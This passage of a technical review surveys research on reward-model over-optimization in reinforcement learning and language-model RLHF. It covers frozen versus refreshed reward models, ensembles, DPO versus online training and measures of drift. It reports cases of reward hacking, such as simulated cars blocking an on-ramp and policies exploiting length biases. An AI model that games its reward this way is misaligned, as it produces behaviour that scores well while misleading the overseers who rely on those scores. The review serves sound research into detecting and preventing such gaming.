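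Averaging helped because the five networks made different errors in the outer room, so extreme scores partly cancelled out. These errors resemble the noise that Zhu and colleagues describe for rarely labelled responses. Unlike poor guidance for beginners, a falsely high score could also mislead the original agent if it explored further and reached the wrong place. Evaluating the agent before then would not reveal this problem.

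### Repaired rewards and longer optimization

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested retraining in more realistic simulations. The method starts with a human-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a simulated judge compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far. The comparisons tend to expose the reward's remaining flaws because each round's agent exploits them.

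The original rewards had serious flaws. In a traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that the vehicles already on the motorway could go faster. A reward for managing a pandemic left out the political damage caused by lockdowns, and the agent kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health.

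Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them from three random starting points. When the new agents trained for as many steps as the earlier agents had during repair, they performed near-optimally in all three simulations. With more steps, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic simulation and improved in the pandemic simulation. In glucose monitoring, it eventually deteriorated, after substantially more training than the earlier agents had received during repair.

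The researchers link this to the number of training steps and advise training new agents for no longer than the agents used during repair. If an agent needed 10 million steps to discover a flaw, but the agents used during repair trained for only 5 million, none of the comparisons would show the flaw being exploited, and the correction would be unlikely to remove it.

They did not test this mechanism, and it does not explain why the other two simulations did not deteriorate. Glucose monitoring differs from them in at least two ways that might matter. The correction method works best when the original reward is too generous, whereas the glucose reward penalized some treatment that was good for the patient. Its episodes also last 5,760 steps, compared with 300 for traffic and 192 for the pandemic, so small errors at each step have more time to add up. Three starting points per simulation are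 not enough to decide between these explanations.

In the traffic and pandemic simulations and a small gridworld, the competing methods were less stable. Their true performance could oscillate or decline as more labels were added, because small changes in the learned reward sometimes caused large changes in the policy. With such a method, the quality of the frozen reward model depends partly on when labelling stops.

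New labels also don't help if the reward model no longer learns from them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a robotics experiment that trained a reward model on demonstrations, then switched to preference labels at 400,000 steps. The gradient, which determines how much each update changes the model, fell almost to zero, and the model stopped changing. Performance levelled off far below that of a method that kept the original reward fixed and learned a separate correction from the labels. The labelling schedule alone would not have revealed that the first reward model had effectively stopped learning.

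### The same agent after people leave

A few studies follow the same agent after feedback ends. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 volunteers trained agents on a bowling game, a maze with a hidden treasure, and hide-and-seek. Each volunteer watched an agent and continuously rated its performance by moving a mouse, while a neural network learned to predict these ratings. After ten minutes the volunteer stopped, and the agent trained for ten more minutes on the network's predicted ratings. In the harder tasks, the guided agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of agents trained without human guidance.

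*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used the same volunteers' ratings but continued training for longer after feedback stopped. Training ran for another 15 minutes after 5 minutes of feedback in bowling, and for another 50 minutes after 10 minutes of feedback in the other two tasks. Volunteers had rated similar behaviour very differently at different times, perhaps because they first rewarded an agent for exploring and later expected it to reach its goal. Ji and Chen therefore changed how the reward model learned from the ratings. They compared ratings only within five-second windows, when a person's standard was likely to be stable, and turned them into preferences.

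Whether this helped depended on the quality of the feedback. With ratings from the 15 volunteers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the new method beat the original one in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50, it did slightly worse in the treasure maze. The best results came from training a reward model for each of the 50 volunteers, having these models vote on which behaviour was better, and training a final reward model on the votes. In the maze and hide-and-seek, agents trained this way did better than those trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

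So an agent can make good use of a learned reward for several times as long as people spent giving feedback. But two features of these studies limit what we can learn from them about the harm of stopping feedback. The method adds predicted human feedback to the task's own reward, such as 10 points for reaching the treasure, so an agent that exploited the predictions and ignored the task would lose the task's reward. The studies also have no comparison group whose volunteers kept giving feedback. To measure the harm of stopping, researchers would need to copy an agent when feedback ends and continue feedback for only one copy.

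The task's own reward may matter a great deal. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained agents in a maze and a taxi game with a simulated observer who left at a set time. They report that the observer's departure made earlier algorithms learn less well, while their own coped. Their algorithm learns separately from human feedback and from the task's reward, and gradually reduces the weight of the feedback to zero, so by the end of training, errors in the predicted feedback have almost no influence on the agent's actions.

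*UBP2* (2026) describes an agent for simulated control that plans its exploration while it can still ask for comparisons, then switches to a policy trained on the learned reward when its label budget runs out. The agent succeeded earlier than the alternatives on most tasks, but the alternatives explored differently, so the results do not isolate the effect of running out of labels.

In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), agents had stopped improving at a task that involves finding a key to open a door. The researchers gave them targeted feedback, which the agents learned from by imitation, and then resumed ordinary training on the true reward for 100,000 steps. The same amount of extra training without feedback did not solve the task. After sufficiently strong feedback, agents kept succeeding during the extra training, although the success rate fell slightly in the group with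 the most feedback. Feedback could end without much loss in this small task because the remaining reward was correct, whereas the new agents in Montezuma's Revenge had only a learned reward to follow.

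## Language-model experiments with a simulated human judge

A program cannot compute the true reward for a chatbot's answer as it can for a video game, so researchers often use a large reward model in place of the human judge. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and a policy trains on the smaller model's scores. The gold reward model can also score the policy's later responses, so researchers can track the "true" reward after labelling stops.

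### A large model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judge was an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the response it scored higher as better. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then froze the models.

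They then optimized against the frozen models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They collected no new labels in either case.

The judge is deliberately much larger than the models that learn from it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this difference imitates learning from humans, whose preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The smaller model probably cannot match the judge's standard exactly, which creates the mismatch that the theoretical argument about policy drift requires.

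The method's weakness is that the judge has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues note that labels can differ from what people actually want, for example when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. An experiment that uses the judge's scores as the truth cannot detect this. The gold reward model is also frozen, so its scores can become less reliable as the policy drifts.

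In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. But people had written all of those stories, and the trained policies wrote differently. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy version that the judge rated highest began with the same line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect an opening repeated across hundreds of them.

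Raychev and colleagues also used a larger model from the same family to compare 80 pairs of stories from two training methods. It chose the story from the method the gold judge favoured in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

A simulated judge can agree closely with people on ordinary responses and still be an unrealistic substitute for them. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. But training on GPT-4's labels did not reproduce the over-optimization that occurred with human labels. The simulation became more realistic when the researchers used 13 different simulated labellers and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Experiments with simulated judges are therefore better evidence about general patterns than about exact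 thresholds. The main pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, also appears when people do the judging.

### The over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average true reward to 0. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average true reward closely followed these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

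Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. (The weight of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n sampling. True reward then peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, a KL divergence of 25. At a KL divergence of 100 all the gain is gone, and beyond that the responses are worse than the starting policy's. True reward is 2.1 at KL divergences of both 9 and 49, although the frozen reward model's score would normally be much higher at 49.

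These values are only an illustration. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve.

True reward usually declines more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to zero at about 55. In general, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n sampling. The formula probably fails at very small KL divergences, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

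Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range that the labels covered, as in the example of answer length. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

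The same pattern can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences in place of true reward. The formula fitted the results well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

### What delays the decline

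Larger reward models gave better results. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as size increased. The larger models therefore mainly delayed and softened the decline. In the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a policy with 4 billion parameters benefited from a judge with 14 billion, so the advantage of size continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy.

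A judge that was more accurate on old responses did not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of one judge as it learned to reproduce the gold model's choices. A version with about 79% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with about 82%. Both accuracies were measured on human-written stories, not on the stories the policy later wrote.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models of Gao and colleagues predicted the judge's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the results substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

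Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of label count more precisely, using a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 labels. They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true values of responses follow a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

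M is the number of labels, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, 10,000 labels allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and 100,000 labels allow at most 3.9. The useful KL divergence rises from about 5.3 to 7.6 nats. Each doubling of the labels adds about 0.7 nats, so a developer who stops labelling has a roughly fixed amount of useful optimization left.

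In the experiments, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy rather than training a new one. Their theorem also assumes that the compared pairs are independent of the true values. Refreshes violate this assumption because earlier labels influence which responses the policy generates and the judge compares. The limit therefore applies to labels collected in advance and may not apply to a refreshed dataset.

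Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier. At any given KL divergence, the policy had about the same true reward with or without the penalty, although the penalty increased the predicted reward. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A smaller experiment compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

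### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several reward models protected new agents in the two-room grid. Coste and colleagues tried averaging and two more cautious rules on language models, using five reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. If the five models give response A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give response B a score of 1.5, averaging puts A ahead by 2 to 1.5. The second rule takes the lowest score, which puts B ahead by 1.5 to 1. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average to penalize disagreement between the models. The variance for A is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5, A scores 0 and B still scores 1.5.

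In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimization. When the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Simple averaging still led to over-optimization with these noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but they also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it during the 3,000 training steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

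Ensembles cannot correct a mistake that all their members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that survived because every reward model made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

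*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) repeats the warning that evaluators with different seeds or models may still make the same errors under optimization. It also cites Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between ensemble members was only weakly related to their errors. Agreement between reward models is therefore poor evidence that a new kind of response is good, especially when the models learned from the same labels.

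### Four rounds of new labels

Before anyone had tested refreshes in this setting, Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the result. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, true reward should be

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 7.4, a single frozen reward model produces no gain. Four rounds would produce a gain of 5.1, compared with a peak of 1.4 with one reward model. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

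Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some experiments, on these choices. Finally, they trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the frozen reward model for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds and measured true reward on 2,000 other prompts.

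In the first round, the reward model had learned only from the starting policy's responses, so this round shows what happens without a refresh. Average true reward fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. After refreshes, true reward stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round's training restarted from the original policy. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed from round to round, but for most settings the gains flattened after the third round. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round in every setting.

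The collapse in the first round may be worse than a typical developer would see. The reward model was trained on 1,000 labels, fewer than the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed, although that minimum may differ between models. Some of the later improvement could therefore come from improving a very weak reward model.

Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing earlier reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to the results of keeping all the labels.

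### Newer labels or more labels

A refresh that keeps the old labels makes the dataset both fresher and larger. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels, so we can examine the two benefits separately. In all the settings below, each round restarted from the original policy.

| Training data for the reward model | Labels | Responses compared | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | starting policy's | negative beyond KL 200 |
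| Fourth round, newest labels only | 1,000 | latest policy's | stays positive |
| Fourth round, sample from all rounds | 1,000 | mixed | stays positive, slightly higher |
| Fourth round, all labels | 4,000 | mixed | highest, especially at KL 50–200 |

The first two rows have the same number of labels, so the improvement must come mainly from the source of the responses. This is good evidence that fresh labels help in themselves, although the newest-only setting had just four seeds. The last two rows use similar mixtures of old and new labels, and the larger dataset gave better results. Both freshness and quantity therefore seem to matter.

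The table does not show how a developer should spend a fixed labelling budget. By the fourth round, the newest-only method had collected 4,000 labels and discarded 3,000 of them. A fair comparison would need a reward model fitted to 4,000 labels on the starting policy's responses, and Wolf and colleagues did not include one.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares offline and periodic label collection. The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The offline method collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses. The periodic method collected labels on the latest policy's responses. After every 25,600 labels, it restarted the policy and repeated the whole training process, keeping the old labels. With the same total number of labels, the judge preferred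 the periodically refreshed policy's responses much more often. The offline method kept its best saved version, so the difference does not simply come from training it for too long.

The paper's main result is for a method that updated both models after every 64 labels and asked about the pairs on which its reward estimates disagreed most. This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

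Earlier algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, even though they also updated continually on fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive number to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat what it has just written. Outdated feedback probably did not cause these collapses, because the reward model was still learning from new labels. More labels may therefore not fix a drop in quality during training.

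### Restarting the policy or continuing it

New labels can correct a reward model without repairing a policy that has already trained on the flawed version. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round from the original policy with continuing from the latest one, and found restarting the most reliable. The continued policies over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The restarted policies improved every round, even though their reward models learned from the same kind of mixed sample of labels.

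Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimization, the policy's responses were so predictable that it rarely produced alternatives, and reinforcement learning can reinforce a better response only if the policy sometimes produces one. The Atari agents did recover from reward hacking, perhaps because labels arrived throughout training, so the agents had less time to exploit each mistake.

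A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final policies. This gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs that had over-optimized most severely. Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting, which discards both useful and harmful learning.

These results also qualify the prediction from the over-optimization formula. The formula assumes that training continues from the current policy, the option that did worst here. But it also assumes that each round covers only a short distance, and these policies had trained well past their peak before the new labels arrived. If training paused earlier, continuing from the same policy might be safe. For a developer who has already trained too long on a frozen reward model, the safer plan is to go back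 to an earlier version of the policy and train it on the refreshed reward model.

### What the measures of drift leave out

These experiments use three measures of drift, each of which can miss a serious problem. The simplest is true reward minus predicted reward, averaged over the policy's responses. It becomes more negative as the reward model overrates the policy. Because it is an average, many responses that are slightly better than predicted can offset a few disastrous ones. It also requires the two reward models to use comparable scales, and it needs a judge that can score every response, which developers who rely on human feedback don't have.

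KL divergence can be measured without a judge, but it does not show whether a change was good. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase it without affecting reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially. It is also a poor basis for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reaches the same result as best-of-n sampling at a much higher KL divergence.

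Reported KL divergences may not be comparable between studies. Coste and colleagues estimate KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio, because the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative. The two estimates agree when the policy has barely changed, but if every response has a log ratio of 20, the true KL divergence is 20 nats and their estimate is 200. Wolf and colleagues build on the same setup, and if they use the same estimate, their threshold of 200 corresponds to a much smaller true divergence. The threshold is therefore unsuitable as a general safety limit.

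Wolf and colleagues introduced the third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to detect differences that averages hide. They rescale each reward model's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then compare the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here r and r′ are scores from the trained reward model, g and g′ are scores from the gold one, and k measures the similarity of two scores, from 1 when they are equal towards 0 as they move apart. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, the terms cancel and MMD is zero. Suppose the gold model scores nine responses at one-third and the tenth at −3, while the trained model scores five at 1 and five at −1. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but MMD is positive because only the gold model gives one response a very low score.

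In every round of the experiments, MMD first fell as the policy approached the responses that the labels covered, then rose again at high KL divergence. This happened most quickly in the first round. These mismatches were not visible in the average scores alone.

But MMD does not measure whether the two models agree about any particular response. If the gold model scores three responses at −1, 0 and 1 and the trained model scores them at 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical but the rankings are opposite. Work on refitting without new labels measures ranking accuracy on the policy's current responses, which would catch this error. Rescaling also removes any constant difference between the models, so MMD cannot detect that a reward model overrates every response by the same amount. In the final round, keeping only the newest labels gave a consistently low MMD, but keeping all the labels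 produced a better policy.

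## Comparisons of online and offline preference learning

Offline preference learning can still over-optimize, even though it never uses a reward model to score new responses, because the labelled pairs go out of date as the policy changes. In most controlled comparisons, policies trained offline end up worse than policies trained on their own new responses. In nearly all of these comparisons, a frozen model or an automatic checker judges the new responses, rather than people.

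### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy directly on labels, without first fitting a reward model. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward instead of the policy shows that every policy π is the best one for some reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

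The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. If people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the penalty for that pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The policy acts as its own reward model, and training it means fitting that model to the labels.

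Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. An update then makes the preferred response 20% more likely and the rejected one 20% less likely. The difference between the logarithms is now 0.405. Multiplying it by β gives 0.0405, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.510 and a loss of 0.673. For the predicted preference to reach 0.73, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's would have to rise about 22,000-fold from its starting value. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly produce larger updates than pairs it already ranks correctly.

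The loss depends only on the ratio, so it can also fall when both responses become less likely and unlabelled ones gain probability. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss is 0.616, which is lower than after the first update.

In ordinary RLHF the reward model becomes outdated, whereas in DPO the dataset becomes outdated because it compares responses that the policy no longer writes. Rafailov and colleagues intended these pairs of responses to come from the reference policy. For developers who reuse pairs from another model, they recommend first training the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses. This reduces the mismatch between the dataset and the policy's own responses at the start of training, but not later.

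### Over-optimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven KL penalty strengths. With all three losses, GPT-4's quality ratings rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the dataset. Repeated training on the same labels cannot explain this early decline, because the policy had not yet seen any pair twice. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to the problem. Larger models were also less prone to it.

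Among policies of the same size, neither a policy's loss nor its accuracy at ranking labelled pairs was clearly related to the quality of its responses, so a developer watching these usual training statistics would have missed the peak in response quality. A penalty on length did not prevent over-optimization either.

The paper's explanation is that limited labels leave DPO free to favour unlabelled responses, a weakness that Song and colleagues describe in theory. To test this in practice, the researchers trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the labelled ones became less likely.

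*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. One task was to train a 7-billion-parameter model to put safety before helpfulness. A separate model rated 55% of the DPO policy's responses as safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Training the policy first to imitate the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's figure to 72%. When the researchers instead had the latest policy write new responses and a learned reward model label them, the figure reached 99.9% after four rounds.

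Outdated responses were only part of the problem. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised the figure to 96% without any new responses. The policy from the four rounds was also still much less helpful than the PPO policy.

Stale data is a weaker explanation for their programming results. Automatic tests provided almost perfect feedback on a set of competition problems. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after DPO with new responses, and none after ordinary DPO. New responses and reliable feedback were not enough to make the DPO loss work on this task, so comparisons between PPO and DPO mix the effects of the algorithm and the data.

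### The same labels used in two ways

Tang and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same loss for both methods. They took four public datasets of labelled pairs, on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters learned from the original labels and then relabelled all the pairs. (A preference model does the same job as a reward model, but it reads two responses together and predicts which is better.)

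The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online method, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and froze it. The online policy generated two new responses to each prompt, the frozen model chose one, and the policy trained on that choice. The smaller preference model and both policies had 770 million parameters. The policies started from the same weights and used the IPO loss. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method. They tried only one configuration for the online method, but earlier work had tuned it for summarization.

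They then measured how often the gold model preferred each policy's responses to those of a fixed opponent trained online with the gold model as judge. Both methods over-optimized. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap, which Tang and colleagues present as curves rather than a single number, was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

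Both methods learned about the gold model's preferences only from the same original labels. The gap between them therefore measures the value of new responses when a frozen model judges them, not the value of new human labels. The frozen model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled responses, so it helped most early in training.

### Five explanations for the gap

One possible explanation is coverage, since the online policy learns from a much greater variety of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the frozen model's choice for each, and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset, where the offline policy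 nearly matched the online one. Pairs apparently need to resemble what the policy currently writes, but they don't have to come from its latest version.

Low-quality data was another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training. To test it, the researchers had the fully trained online policy write both responses in each pair and had the gold model label them. An offline policy trained on these much better responses improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. This suggests that a developer refreshing preference data may gain little from labeling a stronger model's responses if the policy being trained cannot yet write such responses.

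The third idea was that online training benefits from a better classifier. The frozen preference model did rank pairs more accurately than the policies, but offline policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies ranked the original pairs slightly worse than chance, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies, which ranked 60–70% of pairs correctly. All the policies, especially the offline ones, became less likely to write the dataset's preferred responses. As in the numerical example, a policy can lower the loss while making both responses in a pair less likely.

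The researchers replaced IPO with simple imitation of the preferred response to test whether the loss caused the gap. The gap remained in two of the three tasks, with chat again the exception. With imitation, shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the gap for this loss even though it does not for IPO.

Finally, they tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed slowly with size but did not close. In two of the three tasks, larger policies made considerably better use of the shuffled online pairs. Today's leading models are much larger, and these experiments cannot show whether the gap would disappear at that scale.

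*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the separate preference model as a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. Zhang instead fits a preference model and then trains the policy offline with its predictions. In the shuffling experiment, the offline policy still lagged when trained on pairs labelled by the frozen model, which seems to count against Zhang's explanation. But those labels recorded only which response the model chose, while Zhang's method uses the predicted probabilities, which also show how confident the model was.

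### How often the policy needs fresh responses

If slightly old responses are good enough, a developer doesn't need to generate new ones after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy of the model wrote the responses while another trained on them. After a set number of updates, the researchers copied the trained weights to the generator. They call this semi-online training when the interval between copies is longer than one update.

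A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For general instructions, a frozen reward model picked the best and worst of several responses, and two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measured the results by having a GPT-4 model compare responses.

| Updates between synchronizations | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
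| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On math tasks, synchronizing every 100 updates worked as well as synchronizing after each one. For general instructions, synchronizing every 5 or 10 updates came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard score was clearly lower with an interval of 10, but the drop did not appear with a different GPT-4 judge.

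Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 updates too unstable for general instructions with their settings. They had only 1,000 prompts for this task, enough for 32 updates, so the model would have trained on each pair about three times before getting new pairs. The instability could therefore come from repetition as well as from outdated responses.

Fresh responses did not protect the policy from flaws in the frozen reward model. Responses to general instructions grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model favoured length. The researchers partly compensated by choosing the version with the best reward after adjusting for length. Online training on general instructions alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, apparently because the reward model did little to penalize the loss of mathematical ability. When the researchers mixed in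 mathematics problems with checked answers, accuracy rose to 57.3%.

Several projects have since adopted semi-online DPO with automatic judges. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to design proteins, and the judges are models that predict the proteins' properties. *SVSR* (2026) applies it to reasoning about images, and a stronger model judges each new batch.

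How much delay a policy tolerates also depends on the algorithm. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs, accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an algorithm whose accuracy stayed at about 46% as the interval between synchronizations grew from 8 to 128 updates. At 128, the widely used algorithm GRPO reached 39%. The rewards in that paper came from automatic checks, which do not become less accurate as the policy changes, so a developer cannot use these intervals to decide how long to keep a frozen reward model.

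### Rounds with a fixed stand-in for people

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe for training in rounds. Few open-source projects can afford new human labels in each round, so the researchers trained a reward model on a large mixture of public preference data and kept it fixed throughout.

They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on example responses. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt became a pair. The policy then trained with DPO on all the pairs so far, with the original policy as the reference. Each round continued from the latest policy, which halved training time compared with restarting and did not reduce performance. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing worked badly, but their policies had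 already over-optimized severely in the first round, under a much weaker penalty.

The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% before preference training to 31.3% after the three rounds, compared with 22.5% after ordinary offline DPO. Fresh responses may not account for the whole difference, because the policy could also have benefited from the reward model's broad training data.

The choice of reward model had a large effect. With another reward model, more biased toward long answers, the same recipe reached only 20.7% on AlpacaEval, slightly below offline DPO. It still beat offline DPO on Arena-Hard, 24.3 to 22.4, though that benchmark seems biased toward long answers. With the original reward model, a length penalty shortened the average response by about 42% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 38.1%, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1 to 22.1.

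Dong and colleagues still based their choice of final model on human evaluation of responses to randomly selected prompts, although nobody labelled new responses for training. They could have released a version with a win rate of 44.8%, but it did much worse on academic tests. The human evaluation helped them avoid a version that had been optimized too far for benchmark scores.

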